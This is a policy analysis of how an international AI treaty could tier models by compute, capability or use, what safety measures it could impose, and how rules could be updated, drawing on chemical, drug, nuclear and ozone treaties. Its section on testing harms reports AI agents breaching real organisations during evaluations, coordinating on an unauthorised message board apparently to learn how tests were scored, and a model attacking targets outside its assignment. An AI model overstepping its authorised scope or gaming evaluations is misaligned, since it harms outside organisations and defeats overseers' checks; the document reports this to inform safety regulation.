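*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that most proposals for an AI treaty use training compute as the first test of which models to cover. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Developers can also estimate training compute before training starts, when they can only guess at the model's abilities.

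The usual estimate is 6 × parameters × training tokens. The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training process corrects it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

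Training Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) but fewer than 10²⁶, by a rough estimate. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10²⁶.

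The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An official who mistakenly counted all the parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The correct figure is more troubling for a regulator because it puts V3 well under the threshold, yet R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, performed about as well on many tests in January 2025 as o1, then one of OpenAI's best models.

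Algorithmic progress also weakens any fixed compute threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below the EU's threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take about 4.6 × 10²³, not much more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, or from about fivefold a year to less than twofold. Dario Amodei's estimate of a yearly doubling is near the bottom of this range, and sixfold is just above the top. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues,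 2025) found that much of the gain appears only in large training runs and that small models have improved far more slowly. If so, dangerous abilities may take longer to reach small developers than the simple division suggests.

The parties would also have to agree on the purpose of the compute threshold. They would have to lower it regularly to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, but raise it to cover only the few leading developers, because those developers use more compute every year. The research organisation Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, two years after GPT-4 became the first. A treaty meant to prevent mass harm has more reason to cover models with the dangerous ability than to cover only the leading developers.

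Newer training methods also weaken the measure. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used a later stage of training in which a model practises solving problems step by step, and they let the finished model spend more computation on each question. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its less capable predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it had focused on this later stage. A user with many chips can also get better results from the same model by letting it work for longer, and that computation does not count towards the training total. Scholefield and colleagues found that specialists disagree about whether a threshold should include computation after the first stage of training or during use.

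### Tiers based on capability

A capability threshold would not become outdated as a compute threshold does, because a model that can break into a power grid is equally dangerous whether its developer used 10²⁶ FLOP to train it or a hundredth as much.

The leading AI companies already set capability thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI's highest level for hacking ability is "Critical", which broadly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model without safeguards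 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that it had not crossed CB-2.

Another company or a government could reach a different conclusion about CB-2 from the same tests, because the answer depends heavily on what counts as significant help and what counts as novel. The two companies' scales also don't correspond to each other. A treaty would need one scale for everyone, applied by somebody other than the developer.

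Better evidence might narrow the disagreement. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's suggestion that governments look for tests that would clearly justify an intervention, such as a randomised trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon. Hong and colleagues ran a harmless version of that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models while attempting laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

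Four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with AI completed the core workflow, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, but even this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

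That range includes both a modest hindrance and a very large benefit. If a treaty covered any model that "significantly helps a novice", the trial could not have shown whether these models qualified. So few people finished in either group that only a huge effect would have shown up in the main result. The trial also did not test how much the models help experts, who may pose the greater danger. By the time the results appeared, developers had replaced the models with better ones, and no government could run a study like this for every release.

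Quicker tests, such as written questions about laboratory methods, are better at ruling out dangerous abilities than at confirming them. Righetti points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding someone through an experiment. Even a failed test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, because rewording the questions can change the score considerably.

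### Tiers based on use

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. It prohibits some practices, imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" uses, requires transparency for certain others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Legislators later added separate rules for general-purpose models, including the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Llerena criticised the 2022 draft because the Commission could add a high-risk use only if it fell within one of eight listed areas and was at least as risky as the uses already on the list. Covering a severe danger outside those areas would have required amending the Act.

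Schuett rates how a system is used as the best criterion for avoiding over-inclusiveness, because regulators often want to prevent harm in one particular setting. This criterion is much less helpful for a general-purpose model, which has no particular setting, and Schuett says the same of AGI. It also applies too late to stop the theft of dangerous weights or a model's escape during testing, though it could still justify exempting a large model that only forecasts the weather.

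### Two proposals with tiers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is a complete draft treaty with two compute thresholds. Developers of systems above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security and outside audits. The parties would prohibit the development, possession and use of systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, by armed forces as well as companies. The parties would review the upper threshold at least once a year, and a future agency could lift the ban if it found compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

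These thresholds are very low. GPT-3, which Llerena treats as harmless, used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and would have needed safeguards. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example above is 36 times over the limit, and because the draft prohibits possession, everyone who had downloaded such a model would be breaking the rules. A government would have to believe the danger was imminent and severe before it agreed to outlaw products its citizens already use every day.

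The draft sets precise compute thresholds but defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which are less exact but faster to process. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of the computation it was meant to limit. Its definition of AI largely repeats one from an American defence law that Schuett lists as vague. This vagueness does little harm where the treaty relies on compute thresholds, but the draft also bans "human-level" AI at any level of compute, and the parties would have only the definition to decide what that ban covers.

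*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes four tiers based on assessed risk, meaning the likelihood of a catastrophe multiplied by its severity.

1. Negligible risk: no internationally coordinated restrictions.
2. Manageable risk: everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence. National authorities could issue licences under common standards, which might require outside testing and protection of the weights against theft.
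3. Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system, so that competition does not tempt anyone to neglect safety.
4. Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until adequate means of control exist.

This design would not become obsolete when efficiency improves, and it leaves politicians to decide how much risk to accept, which they can reasonably do. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare it with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below one in 10,000 a year. The proposal's weakness is that nobody has data for AI models comparable to the known failure rates of pumps and valves, which engineers use to estimate a reactor's risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at a very early stage and recommend using the most cautious estimate in a reasonable range. With present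 knowledge, a sufficiently worried expert could put almost any frontier model in the third or fourth tier.

Miotti's tiers are easy to apply but likely to cover the wrong models, while those of Cass-Beggs and colleagues aim at the right models but offer no dependable way to identify them. Scholefield and colleagues found that the threshold at which regulation would begin ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP across other proposals, a ten-thousandfold difference. Their own proposal leaves the figure to national AI safety institutes.

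### Which combination works best

The table below judges the three criteria by Schuett's six requirements, as they would apply to high-risk AI.

| Requirement | Training compute | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | poor, covers large harmless models | good, if the tests are sound | good |
| Not under-inclusive | poor, and worse every year | fair, misses abilities nobody tests for | poor, applies too late |
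| Precise | good, once the parties agree what counts | poor | good |
| Understandable | fair | good | good |
| Practicable | good | poor, since strong evidence is slow and costly | fair |
| Flexible | poor without regular revision | good | fair, new uses keep appearing |

Schuett is more favourable to capability, rating it both precise and practicable. But his examples are simpler, such as whether a machine can physically move things. It is harder to determine whether a model gives significant help to a would-be terrorist, as the biology trial showed.

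No single criterion meets every requirement, and Schuett recommends combining them. Compute and capability complement each other especially well, because compute is strong on precision and practicability, where capability is weakest. A treaty could use a fairly low compute threshold to decide who must notify the authorities and test their models, then use the test results to assign each model to a tier. The low threshold would cover many harmless models, but most of them would require only some paperwork and a round of tests. The CWC similarly requires plants to declare small amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals but sends inspectors only at ten times those amounts.

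A treaty that sets its scope by training compute would also need a way to cover dangerous models below the threshold. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a developer above that threshold can argue that its model does not pose such risk. Biden's executive order partly addressed the same problem by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An AI treaty could adopt both the designation power and the lower threshold, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention has a residual class for unlisted chemicals.

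The difficult cases would be models whose tests are inconclusive, which may be true of most frontier models. The treaty could place these in the stricter tier until the developer shows that they lack the dangerous ability. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, tightening its controls before establishing that the model was Critical. This rule makes the best use of tests that are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one, and it gives developers a reason to improve the tests. But it would also keep some harmless and valuable models under heavy restrictions for months. This would mainly hurt American and Chinese companies, whose governments would have to agree to the rule.

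## Safety measures that developers would have to take

Llerena's test for the third feature, safety measures, is easy to pass. Any substantive requirement that reduces the relevant risk is enough, even a bare promise to behave well, so all eleven of his treaties qualify. For some he cites a particular article, such as the Montreal Protocol's rule on reporting data, but for the BWC he writes only "Yes". The BWC requires its parties not to make biological weapons, to destroy or convert existing stocks within nine months and to pass the necessary national laws, but it does not require them to prove that they have done so.

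A more useful test is whether a treaty requires a specific act, sets a time for it and ensures that it leaves something an outsider can examine, such as an inventory, a sealed building or a test result. A duty that fails this test still has some value, because it gives other states grounds for complaint and a well-meaning government a reason to legislate, but a government that fears its rivals are cheating wants evidence.

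The CWC passes this stricter test easily. Under the text published by the OPCW, a new party has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons it holds, give their exact locations and a detailed inventory, and submit a general plan for destroying them. It must then let inspectors check the declaration, and it may move the weapons only to a destruction plant. Factories that made them must stop work at once and close within 90 days. The original parties had ten years to finish the destruction, and had to submit a detailed plan before each year's work and a report after it. The United States missed that deadline badly and finished only in July 2023, but the other parties could follow the delay year by year.

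The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make the banned activities a crime for people and companies on its territory, but sets no deadline for doing so. An AI treaty would depend heavily on a similar requirement, because the leading developers are companies.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety falls between the BWC and the CWC. Governments wrote it after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and it covers civilian nuclear power plants on land. About every three years, each party reports on how it meets its obligations, the others send written questions, and groups of countries discuss the answers in Vienna. IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* calls this a "non-coercive peer review mechanism". The convention has no sanctions and, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats, no verification provisions. Outsiders can check whether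 a government submitted its report, but the report is the government's own account. In a survey for *Nuclear Safety*, a 2010 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, half of the parties that replied said the lack of performance metrics limited the convention's usefulness.

Participation is also uneven. According to the *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 87 of the 98 parties attended the April 2026 meeting, 13 sent no national report and 11 sent theirs late. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less. Parties also answered all but 79 of the 5,481 written questions. However, China, which has dozens of reactors, reported late.

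Peer review suits reactor safety because a government has its own reasons to prevent a meltdown at home. With AI, a government may worry more about falling behind a rival than about an accident, and a peer review every three years would do little to change that.

### Seven measures proposed for AI

Between them, Llerena and Scholefield et al. describe seven measures that a treaty could require of developers above its risk threshold. The table shows how each would work and what an outsider could examine.

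| Measure | Who acts, and when | Who must prove what | What an outsider could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | the developer gives testers access before release | the testers must find a danger | test results, which others can try to repeat |
| Licensing | the developer applies before training, before release or both | the developer must show that the model meets the standard | the application and the decision |
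| Conformity assessment | the developer submits to an assessor before release and again later | the developer must show that it meets each requirement | the certificate and the records behind it |
| Protection of weights | the developer, from the start of training | the developer must satisfy a security auditor | the defences, by attempting a break-in |
| Incident reporting | the developer, within a fixed time after an incident | nobody has to prove anything | the reports, compared with victims' accounts |
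| Duties after release | the developer, as long as the model is in use | the developer must keep reassessing the risk, but the regulator usually has to justify a withdrawal | the reassessments, and a withdrawal drill |
| Review before publication | the researcher or company, before publishing | the author must show that publication is safe enough | the written review, if the author has to file it |

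Llerena cites a 2023 survey in which 98 per cent of experts agreed at least somewhat that companies should commission outside testing before releasing a powerful model. He suggests minimum standards for the testers' experience, resources and access. A tester with "black-box" access can only use the model as a customer would, while "white-box" access can extend to the weights and allow retraining. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal that private firms run the routine black-box tests and government testers with security clearances run the more sensitive ones.

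Testing misses any danger that nobody thought to look for, and if it is done only before release, it also misses anything that goes wrong during training. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has said that tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. Testing is also harder under a treaty, because governments are unlikely to let foreign officials handle their companies' model weights. Each government would therefore test its own developers' models, and the others would have to accept the results. China, for example, would have to trust American tests of American models.

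Licensing makes it illegal to train or release a high-risk model without a regulator's permission. A release licence resembles the approval of a new medicine, and on its own would not cover models that a company uses only internally. A training licence takes effect before the dangerous weights exist, but the regulator has to judge a model that nobody can test yet. Llerena would have each party set up two national bodies, as CITES does for trade in endangered species. A scientific authority would assess the likely harm and have the final word on scientific questions, and a management authority would grant or refuse the licence. He warns that licensing could entrench existing companies, and that a ban on unlicensed releases might face a free-speech challenge in the United States.

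Conformity assessment is similar to licensing but less strict. An assessor, often a private firm, checks the developer against a list of requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU's AI Act uses it for its own "high-risk" class, although a change that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Auditors can also examine a company's safety culture, meaning whether its staff put safety first in practice. The IAEA does this at nuclear sites by reading documents and interviewing employees. The weak point of these checks is the assessor's independence. Llerena notes that private assessors are less accountable to the public than an elected government, and an assessor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient.

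Theft of a model's weights would undo most of the other measures, because the thief could remove the safeguards and train the model for harm. Rules on protecting weights would not help with published models, whose weights anyone can download. Such rules also conflict with thorough outside testing, since every tester with white-box access could leak the model. Some of the most capable thieves work for the intelligence services of states that would sign the treaty. The parties could promise not to steal each other's weights, but that would be a duty with nothing to back it up.

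Under incident reporting, a developer would tell its national authority about a serious failure, and the authority would warn other parties. The closest precedent is the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which applies when a radioactive release could cross a border and endanger another state. AI has no such physical trigger, so much depends on how the drafters define an incident. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it counts loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so a model's break-in at another company might not qualify. Reporting comes too late to prevent the first disaster, but Scholefield and colleagues expect it to build support for stronger rules, because people often respond only to harm that has already happened. They would also let citizens report incidents.

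Developers' duties would have to continue after release because users can make a model more capable by training it further, connecting it to other software or finding instructions that improve its performance. Tests before release may therefore understate the danger. Llerena suggests regular risk assessments and a means of withdrawing a model quickly. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive as more people depend on the model, and it is impossible once the weights have been published.

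Review before publication is probably the weakest measure. Before publishing a paper or model weights, developers would consider what could happen if the capability became widely available. A review cannot stop a competitor from discovering the same method or an employee from taking it to a new job, and it could slow safety research, which depends on shared results. Review makes the most sense for weights, because developers cannot take them back after release.

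### When testing does harm

A duty to test assumes that the tests themselves are safe, and several in 2026 were not. The Hugging Face breach took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking ability. METR, which Llerena had held up as a model for outside testing under its earlier name, ARC Evals, investigated the breach. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The attackers' main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, so the test probably gave them a motive for the breach as well as the opportunity.

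Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A rule that required only developers to report incidents would therefore have produced a warning later than Hugging Face's disclosure.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Both developers then cut back some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments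 for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

These cases are a poor argument against testing, since a model that breaks into other companies during a test could do the same after release. But a treaty that required testing would also have to regulate how developers did it. The CWC confines most Schedule 1 production to a single inspected facility in each country, and an AI treaty could similarly confine tests of hacking ability to approved facilities with no internet connection.

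The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a contained test can be informative without harming any real organisation. It ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). However, a model may behave differently in a simulation than on a real network.

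The treaty would also need to require that, if testing stops, a model's release wait until someone can test it safely. Anthropic's halt to external evaluations was a sensible precaution, but if unsafe conditions excused developers from testing, they could release untested models when the risk was greatest.

### How far outside auditing goes today

Outsiders already test many frontier models, mostly by agreement with the developer. The British and American government institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September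 2026). The voluntary White House accord that month also provides for an external auditor, but no Chinese company signed it.

These voluntary arrangements give the auditor information but no power over the release. The British institute has no legal authority to block a release, and its findings on Astra became public on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. A developer can also withdraw access if the results become inconvenient. A treaty could, for the first time, make access compulsory and attach consequences to a bad result.

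### Conditional permission or prohibition until safety is shown

Supporters of a treaty disagree about what those consequences should be, and about what developers may do in the meantime. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which development above a compute threshold may continue subject to audits of the model and of the developer's security and governance. National AI safety institutes would oversee testing during development and before release. The institutes could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument that identifies the hazards and gives evidence that the remaining risk is below a set limit. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, its government would have to ensure that development paused. The rules would cover military models and would make no exception for an international laboratory.

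The proposal is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that the developer has to persuade them. But the pause applies if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which suggests that they have to prove the danger. If tests are inconclusive, an institute may be unable to reach either conclusion, and the proposal leaves unclear whether development may continue.

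Each government would also be responsible for pausing its own developers. An American institute might hesitate to stop an American company during a race with China. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, which announced the proposal, compared the problem to climate policy, where large polluters have resisted costs they consider disproportionate.

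Other proposals make prohibition the default. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as other dangerous industries do, so that regulators do not have to prove danger. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that this is not yet possible and suggest that broader risk assessments may be needed instead. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a limit that Llama 3.1 405B probably exceeded.

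Llerena draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to make a philosophical case for prohibition. Sunstein argues that when regulators know little about a harm that would be irreversible, it can make sense to give something up for a delay until they know more, much as an investor pays for an option. A related rule, maximin, is to make the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of building AGI is human extinction and the worst outcome of waiting is slower progress, maximin means waiting. Sunstein recommends maximin only when following it does not impose very high losses. Llerena thinks a ban on unaligned AI would probably meet this condition, but that view is hard to reconcile with his own description of AGI's possible benefits as "almost innumerable". He also thinks the United States is extremely unlikely to accept a complete ban.

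Much of the disagreement is about what developers should be allowed to do while nobody can demonstrate safety. Early safety cases are likely to rest on evidence that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. OpenAI can no longer make that argument about hacking by Astra, which it has classified as Critical. It has to show that its safeguards will hold, which is much harder. If no developer ever manages this, a prohibition that lasts until safety is shown becomes permanent. Under conditional permission, institutes would decide whether development continues, while facing heavy political pressure to allow it. A prohibition would also make evidence of safety harder to obtain, since researchers learn about large models partly by building them. That is the best argument for allowing a joint laboratory, an exception that Scholefield and colleagues reject.

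One compromise would be to shift the burden of proof as a model develops. As long as tests indicated that the model lacked the dangerous ability, training could continue unless the institute justified a pause. Once tests no longer indicated this, training would stop until the developer showed that its safeguards were adequate. Stopping is feasible. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). But OpenAI made that decision itself and can reverse it, whereas under the compromise it would need an institute's agreement to resume.

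## Expert processes for updating the rules

The compute thresholds, tests and security standards in an AI treaty would all need regular revision. Llerena's fourth feature concerns who revises them and how quickly. It combines speed, technical knowledge, and leadership by experts and other interested groups.

These factors can conflict. Consultation with companies, academics, campaigners and nearly 200 governments brings out objections that a small panel would miss, but it takes months. Good technical evidence also takes time to gather, as the trial with laboratory novices showed. Wide consultation can even be dangerous. If experts found that a model could design a biological weapon, consulting widely would spread the news to people who might want one. Llerena would therefore let the treaty's secretariat inform only those who need to know, such as the developer, its government and states at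 risk.

### How the drug conventions reclassify a substance

The three drug conventions have a six-step procedure for moving items between risk tiers, which has been in use for decades. The steps differ slightly among the conventions.

1. **Notification.** A party or the World Health Organization (WHO) tells the UN Secretary-General that a drug may belong in a different schedule. For the chemicals used to make drugs, which the 1988 convention covers, a party or the International Narcotics Control Board does this. The board has 13 elected members.
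2. **Circulation.** The Secretary-General passes the information to the parties, to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs and to whichever body will assess the substance.
3. **Scientific finding.** For a drug, a WHO expert committee assesses how far it causes dependence and harms health. For a chemical, the board decides whether traffickers often use it and whether the resulting drugs cause serious harm. It also considers lawful uses and possible substitutes.
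4. **Vote.** The commission's 53 member states decide, by a simple majority under the 1961 convention and by two-thirds under the other two.
5. **Entry into force.** A decision under the 1961 convention binds each party as soon as it receives notice. Under the other two it takes effect after 180 days.
6. **Appeal.** A party that disagrees can go to the UN's Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 states. It has 90 days to do so under the 1961 convention and 180 days under the others.

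Under the UN drug conventions, scientists assess a substance's dangers and governments decide how to control it. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances makes WHO's findings "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can still refuse a change for economic or social reasons. WHO's advice can also settle a question without a vote. In 2025 it recommended leaving coca leaf in Schedule I of the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. WHO reports that the commission did not need to vote when it considered the matter in 2026, because the recommendation involved no change.

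The 1961 convention also lets the commission require parties to treat a substance provisionally as a Schedule I drug while WHO is still assessing it. Under the 1971 convention, parties need only consider such a step. This difference may explain why the 1961 convention is the only treaty Llerena rates as capable of rapid change. It is less clear why he does not give the 1988 convention a yes for technical knowledge, since he describes the narcotics board's findings under it as determinative on scientific matters.

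In practice, the speed of updates depends heavily on politics. In October 2016, the United States asked for controls on NPP and ANPP, two chemicals used to make the opioid fentanyl. The request went to governments on 25 October, according to CND Blog, which follows the meetings of the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The commission approved it in March 2017, and the controls took effect on 18 October, just under a year after the request went out.

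Reclassifying cannabis took much longer. WHO launched its review on 2 December 2016, and the commission voted exactly four years later to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, the most restrictive category of the 1961 convention, according to *CND monitor* (2022). The vote was 27 to 25 with one abstention. This slower case arose under the convention that Llerena rates as rapid. A new frontier model would probably divide governments more like cannabis did than like two obscure chemicals did, because so much money and national prestige would depend on its classification.

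### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol can change some of its rules quickly, although Llerena marks it "no" for rapid change. The parties can tighten the timetable for phasing out a listed substance, or correct the figure for how much ozone it destroys, by a decision called an adjustment. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. It then binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it.

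The parties have used this power to tighten the rules. The original 1987 text required developed countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Three expert panels, on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, assess the evidence for such decisions at least every four years.

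Under the Montreal Protocol, controlling a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016 the parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, and that amendment entered into force in January 2019. The parties can adjust controls on substances already listed by a vote that binds all of them. An adjustment takes at least about a year, because a proposal must circulate for six months before the meeting and the decision takes effect six months after the official notice. A year is quick for an industry that has to rebuild its factories. For AI, negotiators could copy the binding vote and shorten the periods.

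An AI treaty could also avoid the problem with new substances by defining its annexes broadly. If an annex covered "models above the threshold" and the parties could adjust the threshold, they would not need to amend the treaty to cover a new kind of model.

### Scientific advice on chemical and biological weapons

The CWC has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts who advise the head of the OPCW. Its influence depends on governments taking its advice. *Lost in the Gap* (Crowley and Dando, 2023) reports that in February 2023 the board warned that devices for spreading riot-control agents over wide areas increasingly resembled military equipment and could carry other chemicals. The board has since studied AI, and the OPCW has set up a temporary working group on the subject. But only a party to the treaty can propose a change to the schedules, not the board.

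Changes to the schedules follow a simplified procedure. The OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and its 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after notice of the approval. The whole process takes about a year. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all parties.

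The Novichok poisoning in Salisbury on 4 March 2018 tested this procedure. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents that October, and the council recommended their proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia had a rival proposal, and the matter went to the conference, which adopted both on 27 November 2019, nearly 21 months after the attack. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, after 27 months. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* gives the delay as "almost 17 months", which matches neither the adoption date nor the date the additions took effect.

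The delay did limited damage because the general purpose criterion already made a Novichok agent illegal as a weapon. The only gap was that, for those 27 months, states did not have to declare the agents or open their production to inspection. If an AI treaty relied entirely on thresholds, a dangerous model below them would be subject to no duties until the parties updated the rules. This is a strong reason to add a general duty on developers to prevent mass harm, even if inspectors could seldom enforce it.

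The BWC has no standing scientific body. Its parties review scientific developments mainly at conferences held about every five years. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention and asked it to design, among other things, a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. They hoped to have the results before the end of 2025. The group decides by consensus, and its December 2024 session ended without reaching consensus.

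Crowley and Dando describe another risk, that an issue may be neglected when two expert systems overlap. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both cover toxins (poisons from living things), and the officials responsible for each have tended to leave toxins to the other. AI that designs poisons could be neglected in the same way, since the OPCW deals with chemicals and an AI agency would deal with models. Negotiators would need to write down which body acts first.

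### Llerena's institutions for AI

Llerena adapts the drug control system to AI by proposing three main bodies. A World Artificial Intelligence Organization, modelled on WHO, would assess models impartially. He prefers a permanent agency to a scientific committee that meets only occasionally, like those advising the biodiversity treaties. A separate AI Control Board, modelled on the narcotics board, would advocate for the treaty and press governments whose countries were becoming centres of illicit training. A commission of states would vote on the tiers.

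The process would begin when a party, one of its national authorities, the expert agency or the control board raised a concern about a model. The commission could immediately assign the model to a tier provisionally, and the parties would have to apply that tier's safety measures. Meanwhile, the agency would assess the model, and its findings would be decisive on scientific questions. The commission would then vote. Its decision would take full effect after about 90 days, and a party could appeal it to the Economic and Social Council.

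Llerena separates the agency from the board so that the public can trust the scientists not to campaign. But the separation is incomplete, because he also lets the control board assess AI chips. A Chinese or American chip company could reasonably object that an official advocate for regulation was deciding how dangerous its product was. The expert agency could do both assessments.

The 90-day period in Llerena's proposal also needs reconsidering. He cites the article of the 1961 drug convention that gives parties 90 days to appeal, but decisions under that convention take effect as soon as a party receives notice. Decisions under his proposal would therefore take effect more slowly.

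The table compares the procedures.

| Procedure | Scientific assessment | Decision | Full effect | What a dissenting party can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 drug convention | WHO | 53 states, simple majority | on notice | appeal |
| 1971 drug convention | WHO | 53 states, two-thirds | after 180 days | appeal, or opt out of some controls |
| 1988 drug convention | narcotics board | 53 states, two-thirds | after 180 days | appeal |
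| Montreal adjustment | three expert panels | all parties, consensus or a special majority | after six months | nothing short of withdrawal |
| CWC schedules | the director-general's evaluation | approval if nobody objects, otherwise the conference | after 180 days | force a decision by the conference |
| Llerena's AI treaty | expert agency | commission of states | after about 90 days | appeal |

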